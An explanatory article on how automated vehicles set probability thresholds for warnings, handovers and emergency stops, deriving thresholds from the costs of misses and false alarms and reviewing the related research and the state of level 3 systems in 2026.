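# Setting thresholds for driving-mode transitions and driver warnings in automated vehicles, and the risk they accept

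## Driving modes, handovers, warnings and the thresholds that trigger them

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, at least on some roads and for some of the time, but most such vehicles still depend on a person for the rest. Their software must decide many times a minute whether to keep driving, alert the person, ask the person to take control, or stop. It does this largely by comparing a forecast probability or a measured quantity with a threshold, a value that engineers chose beforehand and that triggers a warning or a change of driving mode when crossed. If engineers set the vehicle to call for the driver at a slight chance of trouble, most calls will be unnecessary, but if they set it to wait until trouble is nearly certain, some calls will come too late or not at all.

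### Who watches the road, and who steps in

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the vehicle drives itself everywhere). Handovers matter most at levels 2, 3 and 4. These levels differ in who has to watch the road and who is the fallback, meaning who must act when the automation cannot continue.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | After a handover request |
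|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, always | The driver, at once | The system may switch off immediately |
| 3 | The automation, while it is on | The driver, once requested | The system drives on for a while, then may stop the vehicle |
| 4 | The automation | The automation | As at level 3, but safety may not depend on anyone answering |

The sequence in the last column comes from *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on how to run takeover experiments. The report also covers cases where a level 2 system overlooks an object or fails outright without issuing a request, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. A crash in China's Jiangxi province in October 2025 happened this way. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety,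 Liability* describes how a Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The crash killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable at level 3 and above, while the driver stays responsible at level 2. An early handover request may therefore shift liability to the driver sooner, which would give manufacturers a reason unrelated to safety to prefer early requests.

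Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to drive only in certain conditions, called their operational design domain. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021), which treats the choice between automation and driver as a problem in decision theory, divides these conditions into three groups: the surroundings, such as road type, traffic, weather and temporary structures; the automation's own behaviour, such as a speed limit; and the state of the vehicle, including tyre pressure. A domain can be very small. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that the American version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

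The same paper defines three driving modes for the vehicle. In automated mode the system drives, and in manual mode the person does. Emergency mode is also automated but is designed only for safety. The vehicle heads for a safe spot, stops as fast as it can, and cannot leave emergency mode until it has stopped.

### A trip towards roadworks

In this example, a level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads. Its design domain excludes lanes with temporary markings. The figures are invented, but the order of events follows ISO and the 2021 paper.

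Several times a second, the software estimates the chance that the car will be outside its design domain 20 seconds later, about 560 metres further on at this speed. On open road the estimate is 2%. When a roadworks sign comes into camera range, it rises to 12%, which is above the first threshold of 10% set by the engineers, and the car issues a standard warning with a chime and a message. When the cameras then detect cones and a yellow line, the estimate jumps to 40%, above the second threshold of 25%, and the car issues a critical warning.

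In the scheme of Ríos Insua and colleagues, when the higher threshold is crossed, the software compares how well the automation and the driver are each likely to drive over the next stretch. The car requests a handover if the driver is likely to do at least as well. Otherwise, for example when a camera shows that the driver's eyes are closed, it goes into emergency mode, because the automation is about to reach its limits and the driver would probably do worse.

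If the automation issues the request, it keeps driving while the driver puts the book down, looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. The time this takes is called the takeover time. The time budget, the time available for the takeover, is shorter than the 20-second forecast because the car must still be able to stop if nobody responds. Braking gently from 100 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 130 metres. If nobody has responded after about 15 seconds, the car therefore has to begin its minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop or pull-over it carries out by itself, to avoid running into the roadworks.

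Alternatively, the driver takes over in good time and finds that the cones are on the opposite carriageway. The request was unnecessary, even though the car issued it in line with its thresholds.

### Probabilities and their physical stand-ins

The 10% and 25% in the example are probability thresholds. In symbols, the car issues its critical warning when

Pr(conditions at time *t* + *k* lie outside the design domain | data up to time *t*) > *c*,

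where *k* is how far ahead the forecast looks and *c* is the threshold. Other thresholds of the same form can refer to obstacles or to the driver. The simulated controller in the 2021 paper raises an alarm when the chance of a puddle ahead exceeds 0.25, when the chance of a rock four or five road cells ahead exceeds 0.15, or when the chance that the driver is distracted exceeds 0.9.

Engineers also use quantities that a sensor can measure more directly, such as time to collision (the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) and the number of seconds the driver's eyes have been off the road. These are proxies for what matters, the likelihood of a crash if nothing changes.

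A threshold on a stand-in still implies a probability. Suppose a car warns whenever time to collision drops below three seconds, and suppose that, of all the occasions on which the value stands at almost exactly three seconds, 2% would end in a crash without the warning. The engineers have then declared a 2% chance of a crash high enough to warn about and anything lower too small to bother the driver with, whether or not anybody worked the figure out. (The share has to come from the cases right at the limit. Counting every case below three seconds would bring in the far more dangerous ones at one second and make the threshold look more tolerant than it is.)

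The collision probability implied by a fixed time-to-collision limit also depends on the conditions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, so the time to collision is three seconds. The car covers 20 metres during the one second the driver needs to react. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 metres and stops with 15 to spare. On a slippery road, where it can brake only half as hard, it needs another 50 metres and hits the obstacle. A fixed limit of three seconds therefore accepts more risk on the slippery road, unless the system adjusts the limit. The main advantage of a probability threshold is that it can stay the same while the forecast changes with the conditions, but it requires a reliable forecast.

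A poor proxy can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Some assistance systems judged whether the driver was attentive by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel. City News Service reports that reckless drivers began hanging objects in the car to imitate these pulls, which kept the measurement on the acceptable side of its threshold while the driver was inattentive.

### Misses, false alarms and the trade between them

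A trigger for a warning or handover request has four possible outcomes: a correct alarm (it goes off when needed), a false alarm (it goes off when not needed), a miss (it stays silent when needed) and correct silence (it stays silent when not needed). Correct silence goes unnoticed but is by far the most common outcome on an ordinary trip.

Moving the threshold moves cases between these four. Imagine 1,000 occasions on which a car sees some sign of roadworks, and a well-calibrated forecast, meaning that of the events it gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The software puts the chance of leaving the design domain at 2% on 500 of these occasions, at 10% on 300, at 40% on 150 and at 80% on 50. With exact calibration the car would leave its domain 10 + 30 + 60 + 40 = 140 times. Three possible thresholds then give these results:

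| Threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 100 | 850 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 760 |
| 5% | 130 | 370 | 10 | 490 |

Lowering the threshold from 25% to 5% prevents 30 misses and adds 270 false alarms, or nine for each miss prevented. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the forecast doesn't measure.

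Lowering the threshold usually means fewer misses and more false alarms, but not always. In this example, lowering it from 25% to 15% changes nothing, because no forecast falls between the two. A better forecast, with more of its probabilities near 0% or 100%, could reduce both errors at the same threshold. No sensible threshold can prevent every miss, however. When the sensors fail to detect a stalled trailer, as in Jiangxi, the forecast may stay close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch it would cause very frequent false alarms.

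False alarms can also be dangerous. A needless chime briefly distracts the driver, but a needless handover request gives control to someone who may have been reading a few seconds earlier. Ríos Insua and colleagues call it a fundamental dilemma of level 3 and 4 vehicles that the situations in which the automation most needs a driver to take over are also those in which a distracted driver can do the most harm.

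### The risk that the numbers accept

The three authors regard the thresholds as highly influential on how the system performs, besides the utility function, which is the formula that scores outcomes such as crashes, delay and comfort. They write that the thresholds "help determine the amount of collective risk accepted". Collective risk is the expected harm summed over all vehicles and everyone exposed to them, including other road users.

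In the invented example, a threshold of 25% results in 40,000 misses per million such approaches to roadworks, and a threshold of 5% results in 10,000. These are not counts of injuries, since most misses will end harmlessly and some false alarms will not. But once the fleet is on the road, the threshold determines how many people are exposed to each kind of error, even if an engineer chose it because it felt about right in testing.

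Ríos Insua and colleagues took the threshold values as given, calling them "exogenously determined parameters", and left optimising them to later research.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Few cars on sale today issue level 3 handover requests, and their number in Europe and the United States is shrinking. Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to meet the international requirements for level 3, in December 2021. It offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later up to 95 km/h. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the company left it out of this year's revised S-Class and EQS because of lukewarm demand and high production costs. BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series. S&P Global puts the price of such systems at €6,000 to €7,000. Stellantis shelved its level 3 project in 2025,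 and 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the system never reached the market.

Nearly every account of the retreat from Level 3 mentions cost and weak demand. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* also cites the handover, because it is hard to guarantee that the car will detect the hazard, alert the driver and then drive safely for several more seconds under uncertain conditions.

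Reports differ on whether Mercedes-Benz has given up on level 3. *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains*, a French report on remarks by the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, says it will skip to level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz, which compares the same remarks with earlier statements, finds that the company is still working on a level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no date set.

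China is moving the other way, from a very small base. Its industry ministry approved two level 3 models in December 2025, according to Wu (2025), *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. Changan's Deepal SL03 can use the system at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both on designated roads and without lane changes. Beijing's first batch of level 3 number plates went to three cars, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). Designated companies run the vehicles, and private buyers cannot get one, according to 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026). That item is machine-compiled, but it matches 鉅亨網's report of the ministry's announcement on who operates the cars. In late October 2026, 新浪网's *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些* (2026) still listed only these two models.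 More may follow soon. Volkswagen is testing a level 3 system in Hefei and aims to start deliveries in the second half of 2027, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, and a mandatory national safety standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027.

Supervised systems are far more common. The ministry puts level 2 assistance at 70.5% of Chinese passenger vehicles, presumably new ones, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. China prohibits hands-free driving, so this figure does not count hands-free cars. Elsewhere, supervised hands-free systems are spreading. BMW has a motorway assistant for speeds up to 130 km/h, approved in Germany and several other European countries, and Tesla brought its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to the Netherlands in April 2026, according to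 Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. In the United States, Ford, General Motors and Rivian are extending their systems to more models. Mercedes-Benz plans to release its own, which works hands-free up to 85 mph (137 km/h), to selected Californian owners in December and to the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

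Most people who use automation today are mainly affected by the thresholds for warning a driver who has stopped paying attention. The thresholds for handing control back to a driver who was allowed to look away apply to only a handful of models, mostly at low speed. The next level 3 systems are meant to work at higher speeds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres in each second the driver takes to respond, compared with 17 metres at 60 km/h, Drive Pilot's original limit.

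## Deriving a threshold from the costs of the two errors

The roadworks example used thresholds of 10% and 25% without justifying either. The justification has to come from the costs of the two errors. Once someone has assigned a number to each cost, a few lines of algebra give the threshold.

### From two costs to one number

Suppose the software has two options, to act (by warning the driver or requesting a handover) or to wait, and that the danger is either present or absent. Each of the four combinations has a cost, but only two differences affect the choice:

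- *F*, the extra cost of acting needlessly, is the cost of a false alarm minus that of correct silence.
- *M*, the extra cost of failing to act, is the cost of a miss minus that of a correct alarm.

Let *p* be the probability of danger. Compared with waiting, acting saves *M* with probability *p* and wastes *F* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is the cheaper option when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

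Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the car should act when

*p* > *p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

With *F* = 1 and *M* = 50, *p*\* is 1/51, or about 2%. *p*\* depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so their unit does not matter.

The rule can be checked against the 1,000 approaches to roadworks in the previous section. The last two columns give the total cost of the false alarms and misses. Each false alarm costs 1, and each miss costs 3 in the first of these columns and 50 in the second.

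| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if *M* = 3 | Total cost if *M* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 310 | 5,010 |
| 25% | 100 | 40 | 220 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 370 | 10 | 400 | 870 |
| 1.96% | 860 | 0 | 860 | 860 |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 25%, and that row has the lowest cost. If it is 50 times as bad, the formula gives 1.96%, which means alarming on every approach. This saves very little compared with a threshold of 5%, because the 500 approaches with a 2% forecast are almost exactly at the break-even point. For this reason, small mistakes in setting a threshold tend to add little to the cost, but large ones can add a lot. At *M* = 50, a threshold of 25% more than doubles it.

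*M* is the part of the expected crash cost that a warning or handover avoids, not the full cost of a crash. If a crash costs 1,000 units, and leaving the design domain ends in a crash 8% of the time without a warning and 3% of the time with one, *M* is 5% of 1,000, or 50. If drivers respond so poorly that the figure with a warning is 6%, *M* falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. If handing over to a distracted driver makes a crash more likely than leaving the automation on, *M* is negative, and no probability of danger is high enough to justify the handover.

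*F* depends on the action too, since a needless handover is more dangerous than a needless chime. With *M* at 50 in both cases, an *F* of 1 for the chime gives a threshold of 2%, and an *F* of 10 for the handover gives 17%. This is one reason to set a lower threshold for warnings than for handovers.

### What a threshold of one half implies

The formula also gives the ratio of costs implied by any threshold: *M*/*F* = (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*. A threshold of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 25% implies that it is three times as bad.

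For the driver's state, Ríos Insua and colleagues call 1/2 a natural threshold. The car then checks whether the driver is more likely to be in a good state, such as aware, than in a bad one, such as sleepy or distracted. They add that designers could be more demanding. One half is natural in that it minimises the number of errors, provided the probabilities are right. It also implies *F* = *M*, which means that chiming at a driver who is awake is as bad as failing to notice one who has fallen asleep.

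Few people would agree with that. But if *M* is 50 times *F*, the car must warn whenever it is less than 98% sure that the driver is alert, and with present-day cameras it might chime for much of the trip. A designer who finds this absurd has probably set *F* too low, by considering the effect of one chime on the driver and ignoring the effect of hundreds.

In the same paper's simulated controller, the distraction threshold of 0.9 implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, while the thresholds for rocks (0.15) and puddles (0.25) imply that a miss is 5.7 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm. The simulation's utility function scores a crash into a rock at −100 and a skid on a puddle at −10, a ratio of ten to one. These utilities need not conflict with the thresholds, because the simulated car detects rocks from further away than puddles, so an early alarm may help less with rocks.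 However, the paper does not derive the thresholds from the utilities, or the utilities from the thresholds.

### The same answer from signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, starts from a sensor reading instead of a probability. For example, software might turn each camera image into a score that tends to be higher when roadworks lie ahead. Engineers pick a criterion, and the car raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of dangerous occasions on which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions on which it goes off.

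Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting one against the other for every criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A sensor no better than chance gives a diagonal line, and the better the sensor, the further the curve bends towards a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. In the roadworks example, 140 of the 1,000 occasions are dangerous. The 50% threshold gives a hit rate of 29% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 25% threshold gives 71% and 12%, and the 5% threshold gives 93% and 43%.

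To find the best point on the curve, let π be the base rate, the share of all occasions that are dangerous. The average cost per occasion is

π × (1 − hit rate) × *M* + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × *F*.

Lowering the criterion a little further pays as long as the extra hits save more than the extra false alarms cost. This holds while the slope of the curve is steeper than (1 − π)*F* / π*M*. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more probable that score is when there is danger than when there is none. The car should therefore raise an alarm when

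*L* > (1 − π)/π × *F*/*M*.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the reading, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *L* × π/(1 − π). Substituting this into the line above gives *p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*M*, which rearranges to the first rule, *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). The two rules also agree numerically. With a base rate of 14% and *M* = 50, the criterion for *L* is 0.123. A forecast of 2% occurs on 10 of the 140 dangerous occasions and 490 of the 860 harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.125, which is just high enough for an alarm.

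The longer derivation separates the quality of the sensor, which fixes the curve, from the choice of a point on it, which depends on costs and the base rate. It also explains why a criterion tuned on one road can fail on another. In the example, a reading that means a 40% chance of leaving the design domain has a likelihood ratio of about 4. On a road where leaving the domain is ten times rarer, the same reading means a chance of only 5.5%. With *M* = 3, the reading justifies an alarm only on the first road. A threshold on the probability can stay at 25% on both roads, provided the forecast accounts for the base rate.

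### What a utility function contains

The values of *F* and *M* used so far were invented. A decision-theoretic controller derives them from its utility function, as differences between the scores of outcomes. Ríos Insua and colleagues say this function would typically cover comfort, safety inside and outside the vehicle, fuel consumption, travel time and reaction time. The importance of each can change with the surroundings, so that speed matters more on a motorway than in a residential street.

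In *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*, Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2022) build a generic tree of objectives, propose ways to measure each one, and combine the measurements in a multiattribute utility function, a formula that turns several scores into one. Manufacturers, governments and passengers can tailor each part to their own ethical position. *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, a conference paper by Jamson, Risvas and colleagues that shares two of those three authors, lists these objectives: less fuel, shorter trips, less discomfort, fewer injuries and deaths inside and outside the vehicle, less damage to the vehicle, to infrastructure and to the environment, and less harm to the manufacturer's reputation and to public perceptions. Some have a natural measure, such as minutes or deaths, while others need a stand-in, such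 as the vehicle's movement for discomfort or media attention for reputation.

They propose a multiplicative formula for combining the objectives. For two of them, say safety *s* and speed *v*, each scored from 0 to 1, it takes the form

*u* = *k*<sub>s</sub>*s* + *k*<sub>v</sub>*v* + (1 − *k*<sub>s</sub> − *k*<sub>v</sub>)*sv*.

With weights *k*<sub>s</sub> = 0.8 and *k*<sub>v</sub> = 0.1, a safe, slow trip scores 0.8, a dangerous, fast one 0.1 and a safe, fast one 1. Going from slow to fast therefore adds 0.2 to a safe trip but only 0.1 to a dangerous one. If the weights add up to 1, the last term is zero and the formula is a weighted sum. Giving more weight to injuries outside the car raises *M* for a missed pedestrian, which lowers the threshold probability at which the car should act.

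Any such list is probably incomplete. The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also wanted vehicles to obey traffic rules as a duty to society, drive courteously and avoid excessive caution that disrupts the flow of traffic. Jamson and colleagues' list omits breaking the law and delaying other road users, though needless stops delay them a good deal.

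Researchers can also estimate the weights from people's choices. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and kept the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 out of 30 written scenarios and chose one of two actions for an automated vehicle, or no action. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, the victim's age, the legality of the action and environmental damage. The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model, which finds the weights that best predict the choices.

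The resulting "ethical goal function" has two stages. If one option involves no more than a minor injury and the other a severe injury or a death, the function selects the less harmful option, regardless of other factors. Otherwise it adds up weights, with one set for severe cases and another for mild ones. The researchers based the first stage on behaviour in a pilot study. The main experiment did not test it, because no choice set mixed mild and severe harm.

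The model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a single set of weights averages over real differences. Four in five participants were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. The weights are also hard to transfer to other situations. Severe injury received a positive weight in the severe cases, presumably because the alternative was often a death. A car that applied this weight to injuries in general would favour causing severe injuries over avoiding them. Gros and colleagues describe the model as a first step rather than a complete ethical engine.

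A more basic gap for setting thresholds is that the scenarios stated their outcomes as certain, whereas a threshold trades a small chance of severe harm against a near-certain nuisance. Many participants asked for more context, such as the weather or the uncertainty involved. The researchers reply that a vehicle would account for this when it estimates the attributes. That would supply the probabilities, but not how people would weigh a 2% chance of a death against 49 needless alarms. The first stage does not help either, because if avoiding severe harm always comes first, *M* is infinitely larger than *F*, so *p*\* is zero and the alarm sounds constantly.

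### A threshold that changes with the situation

*F* and *M* also change during a trip. A needless handover does little harm at walking pace and much more in a bend at 130 km/h, so *p*\* should vary with the situation. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a state-dependent threshold, but for the person's readiness to step in rather than for the danger.

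In this model, a machine is in control and a person supervises. If the person tries to take over without a request from the machine, the attempt succeeds with probability *r*, called the override propensity. It stands for everything that makes a person more or less likely to intervene, such as trust and workload. Switching has a cost *h* in the person's attention and effort, and a coordinated handover by the machine adds a cost *a*. If human control would save *S* from then on, an override is worth attempting when *rS* exceeds *h*, so *S* must exceed *h*/*r*. That threshold is 1.4*h* at *r* = 0.7 and 3.3*h* at *r* = 0.3. A coordinated handover always succeeds, and it becomes the better option once *S* exceeds *a*/(1 − *r*).

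An override is therefore the best choice only between those two values, and they leave a gap only if *r* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). This fraction has the same form as *F*/(*F* + *M*) because both are the probability at which two expected costs are equal. It is one half when the switching costs are equal.

The threshold depends on the situation because the costs do. Both costs are quadratic functions of the system's state *x*, described by matrices *H* and *A*, and the threshold becomes *x*ᵀ*Hx* / *x*ᵀ(*H* + *A*)*x*. This closed-form result holds only if the dynamics are linear, the controllers respond linearly to the state, and the person and machine share one objective.

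Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone moving only up and down, with a simulated person whose override propensity the controller was given. They set *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2 for every state, so the threshold was a constant 0.6 and the state-dependent part of the method went untested. Average cost over 1,000 runs was 40.5, which was 6% below the 43.2 when the person always had control and 11% below the 45.6 when the machine did. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which its own results do not support. A simpler rule, which called in the person whenever the tracking error exceeded a fixed limit, cost 55.3, more than never switching. They tried only one value for that limit, so a better one might have done well.

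### Do thresholds matter beyond the utility function?

Ríos Insua and colleagues treat the thresholds as an influence separate from the utility function, which would be wrong for an ideal controller. Suppose the utility function covers every consequence that matters, the probabilities are right, and the software computes the expected utility of every option at every moment. The software then always picks the best option, and *p*\* is the probability at which the best option changes. An engineer who sets the threshold anywhere else either accepts worse results or disagrees with the utility function.

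Their own controller does not meet these conditions, so its threshold affects what the car does. Below the critical threshold, the car stays in automated mode regardless of the utilities. With *F* = 1, *M* = 50, a threshold of 25% and a forecast of 12%, waiting has an expected extra cost of 6 and acting has one of 0.88, yet the car waits. Above the threshold, the car cannot stay in automated mode, and it may enter emergency mode even though the procedure never computes an expected utility for that mode. Crashes and skids fell substantially in their simulation when they changed the thresholds and kept the utility function the same.

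Such a gate is useful in practice because computing expected utilities is the controller's most demanding calculation. If crossing the gate only started the comparison, engineers could set it very low and lose only computing time. Here, crossing it forces a handover or a stop, so a low setting would also cause needless stops. The goal function of Gros and colleagues would also need a gate, and they suggest predefined thresholds for the probability and magnitude of harm to decide which set of weights applies.

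A cap on risk can also override the utility function. Jamson and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires that, over a given distance, the average number of injuries plus two standard deviations stay at or below 1.4, with a limit of 0.25 for deaths. In their simulation, with a weight of 0.1 on safety inside the vehicle, a weight of 0.1 on trip duration met the limits, but any weight of 0.2 or more broke them. A manufacturer who then shifted weight from people outside the car to its occupants, raising the inside weight to 0.7, broke them again. A regulator could similarly cap the probability at which a car may carry on without acting. If the cap is 1% and *F* is 1, the car has to behave as though *M* were 99, even if its utility function sets *M* at 50. This has the same effect as giving misses more weight, but the extra weight comes from the cap and not from anyone's valuation of the harm.

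Some people also prefer that the vehicle follow a rule. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that participants wanted an automated vehicle to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the greatest well-being. No ratio of *F* to *M* can represent this preference, because the preference does not depend on the outcomes.

Leaving out costs to people outside the car can make the threshold too high or too low. Suppose a miss costs the occupants 20 and people outside the car 30. Counting both gives a threshold of 2%, but a manufacturer that counts only the occupants arrives at 4.8% and warns less often. Buyers may not object. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people's preferences for their own car are likely to be more self-serving than what they advocate for automated vehicles in general.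 The threshold comes out too low when the omitted cost is that of a false alarm. If a needless stop costs the occupants 1 and the traffic behind them 4, the right threshold is 9%, but leaving out the traffic gives 2%. In principle, the remedy is to include the missing costs in the utility function. A regulator who cannot see inside the software may find it easier to prescribe a threshold, even though that corrects only one decision at a time.

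Even when the utility function is complete, the best threshold depends on the errors in the predicted probabilities as well as on the costs. If the software consistently reports half the true chance of danger, a car that should act at a 2% chance has to act when the software reports 1%.

Finally, drivers who hear many false alarms may respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which reduces the benefit of the next correct alarm. A utility function that covered months would include this effect, but the one in the 2021 paper covers only the planning horizon. The paper's example horizon is ten steps of half a second, and a loss of trust does not show up within five seconds. If the harm each false alarm did to later responses equaled the irritation it causes now, *F* would be 2 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 3.8%.

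## Forecasting the probability that is compared with the threshold

The threshold from the cost formula leads to the right decision only if the car compares it with a correct probability. A level 3 car needs three probabilities: that it will leave its design domain, that its own perception or planning will fail, and that the driver is unfit to take over. All three have the form shown for the design domain, Pr(event at time *t* + *k* | data up to time *t*). The software can observe more about some of these events than others, so how far engineers can check the forecasts against what happened also varies.

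### Looking *k* steps ahead

Some limits of the design domain are easy to forecast. For example, the car can use its position, speed and map to calculate when it will reach the end of an approved stretch of motorway. Forecasting fog and traffic requires a statistical model. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest, as one option, the local level model, in which the true value drifts randomly from step to step and the sensor adds noise to each reading. Each further step ahead adds the variance of one more random change to the variance of the forecast.

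Suppose the design domain requires visibility of 100 metres and the car currently estimates 130. The uncertainty of that estimate and the sensor noise have a combined variance of 36, and each half-second step of the forecast adds 64. Half a second ahead, the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 metres, so the limit is three standard deviations away and the chance of a reading below it is about 0.1%. Five seconds ahead, after ten steps, the standard deviation is 26 metres and the chance is 12%. With a threshold of 10%, the car warns if it looks five seconds ahead but does not warn if it looks half a second ahead. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on the forecast horizon, and engineers who change one have to reconsider the other.

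A short horizon gives sharper forecasts but leaves less time to act on them. Ríos Insua and colleagues say the horizon *k* should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer.

Their formula gives the probability that the car will be outside its domain at exactly *t* + *k*. The software repeats the forecast at every step, so the forecasts together normally cover the whole road ahead. But if the sensors first detect a short patch of roadworks three seconds away, a five-second forecast misses it because the car will already have passed it by then. Forecasting the probability that the car will leave its domain at any time up to *t* + *k* would include the roadworks. That probability is at least as high, so the same threshold will trigger more often.

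In the 2021 paper, the car also compares each new reading with the earlier forecast. If the reading was very unlikely under that forecast, the car warns of an unexpected change. Such a change may also mean that the forecasting model no longer fits the road.

### Failures of the automation itself

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one neural network to choose steering angle and speed from a front camera and another to predict when the first would go wrong. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal sets. The driving network learned from the first set, the failure predictor learned from the driving network's mistakes on the second, and the third was for testing. The failure predictor needed a separate set because the driving network makes unrealistically few mistakes on data it has learned from.

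The network failed if its steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a fixed limit at any time in the next two seconds. In the test, a person took over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk of failure. When the person drove 10% of the time, the reported safety gain over handovers at regular intervals was 6.9% with limits of 5° and 2 km/h, and 52.5% with limits of 10° and 5 km/h. The researchers suspect that noise in the recordings has too much influence under the stricter limits.

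The method forecasts disagreement with a human, which is not the same as danger. Many failures occurred at intersections, partly because the network had no information about which way the driver meant to turn. Two seconds is also far less than the 15 seconds available in the roadworks example.

Crashes would be a better target, but they are too rare to learn from directly. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, has the robot first predict errors in its own perception, which are common enough to learn from, and then estimate how likely those errors are to cause a failure. If a bad distance estimate has a 20% chance of occurring and leads to a collision 1% of the time, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the forecast probability of a collision.

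### Estimating distraction from blinks

Software has to infer the driver's attention from signs such as gaze, eye closure and hand position. The simulation in the 2021 paper uses invented figures for a single sign, the number of blinks in a time step. Three blinks have a probability of 0.7 if the driver is distracted and 0.1 if she is aware. These figures are reversed for one blink. Two blinks are equally likely in both states, so they are not evidence of either. On a clear road, an aware driver becomes distracted in the next step with probability 0.15, and a distracted driver stays distracted with probability 0.95.

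The paper supplies these tables but not the following arithmetic, which is the present author's. Start with a driver known to be aware. One step later, before any reading, the chance that she is distracted is 0.15. If the camera then counts three blinks, Bayes' rule gives

0.15 × 0.7 / (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.105 / 0.190 ≈ 0.55.

Over the next step on a clear road, the probability changes to 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.59. A second reading of three blinks raises it to 0.59 × 0.7 / (0.59 × 0.7 + 0.41 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91. The table continues the calculation for a clear road.

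| Evidence so far | Distracted now | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be aware | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| Three blinks, once | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| Three blinks, twice | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Three blinks, three times | 98% | 93% | 83% |

The first reading raises the estimate above the paper's threshold of 0.5, and the second raises it above those of 0.75 and 0.9. The controller also has a bad-driver-state alarm, which compares the forecasts for the next five steps, rather than the current estimate, with 0.9. After two readings the highest of these forecasts is 0.88, so the alarm does not go off. A third reading triggers it if only one forecast has to exceed 0.9. If all five must exceed 0.9, the alarm can never go off on a clear road, because the five-step forecast cannot rise above 0.83 there.

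The last column shows that the forecast depends less on the driver's current state when the horizon is long. With these tables, a driver on an endless clear road is distracted 75% of the time, and each step closes a fifth of the gap between the forecast and that figure, whatever she is doing now. Five steps ahead, the forecasts for a driver who is certainly aware and one who is almost certainly distracted differ by only 33 percentage points.

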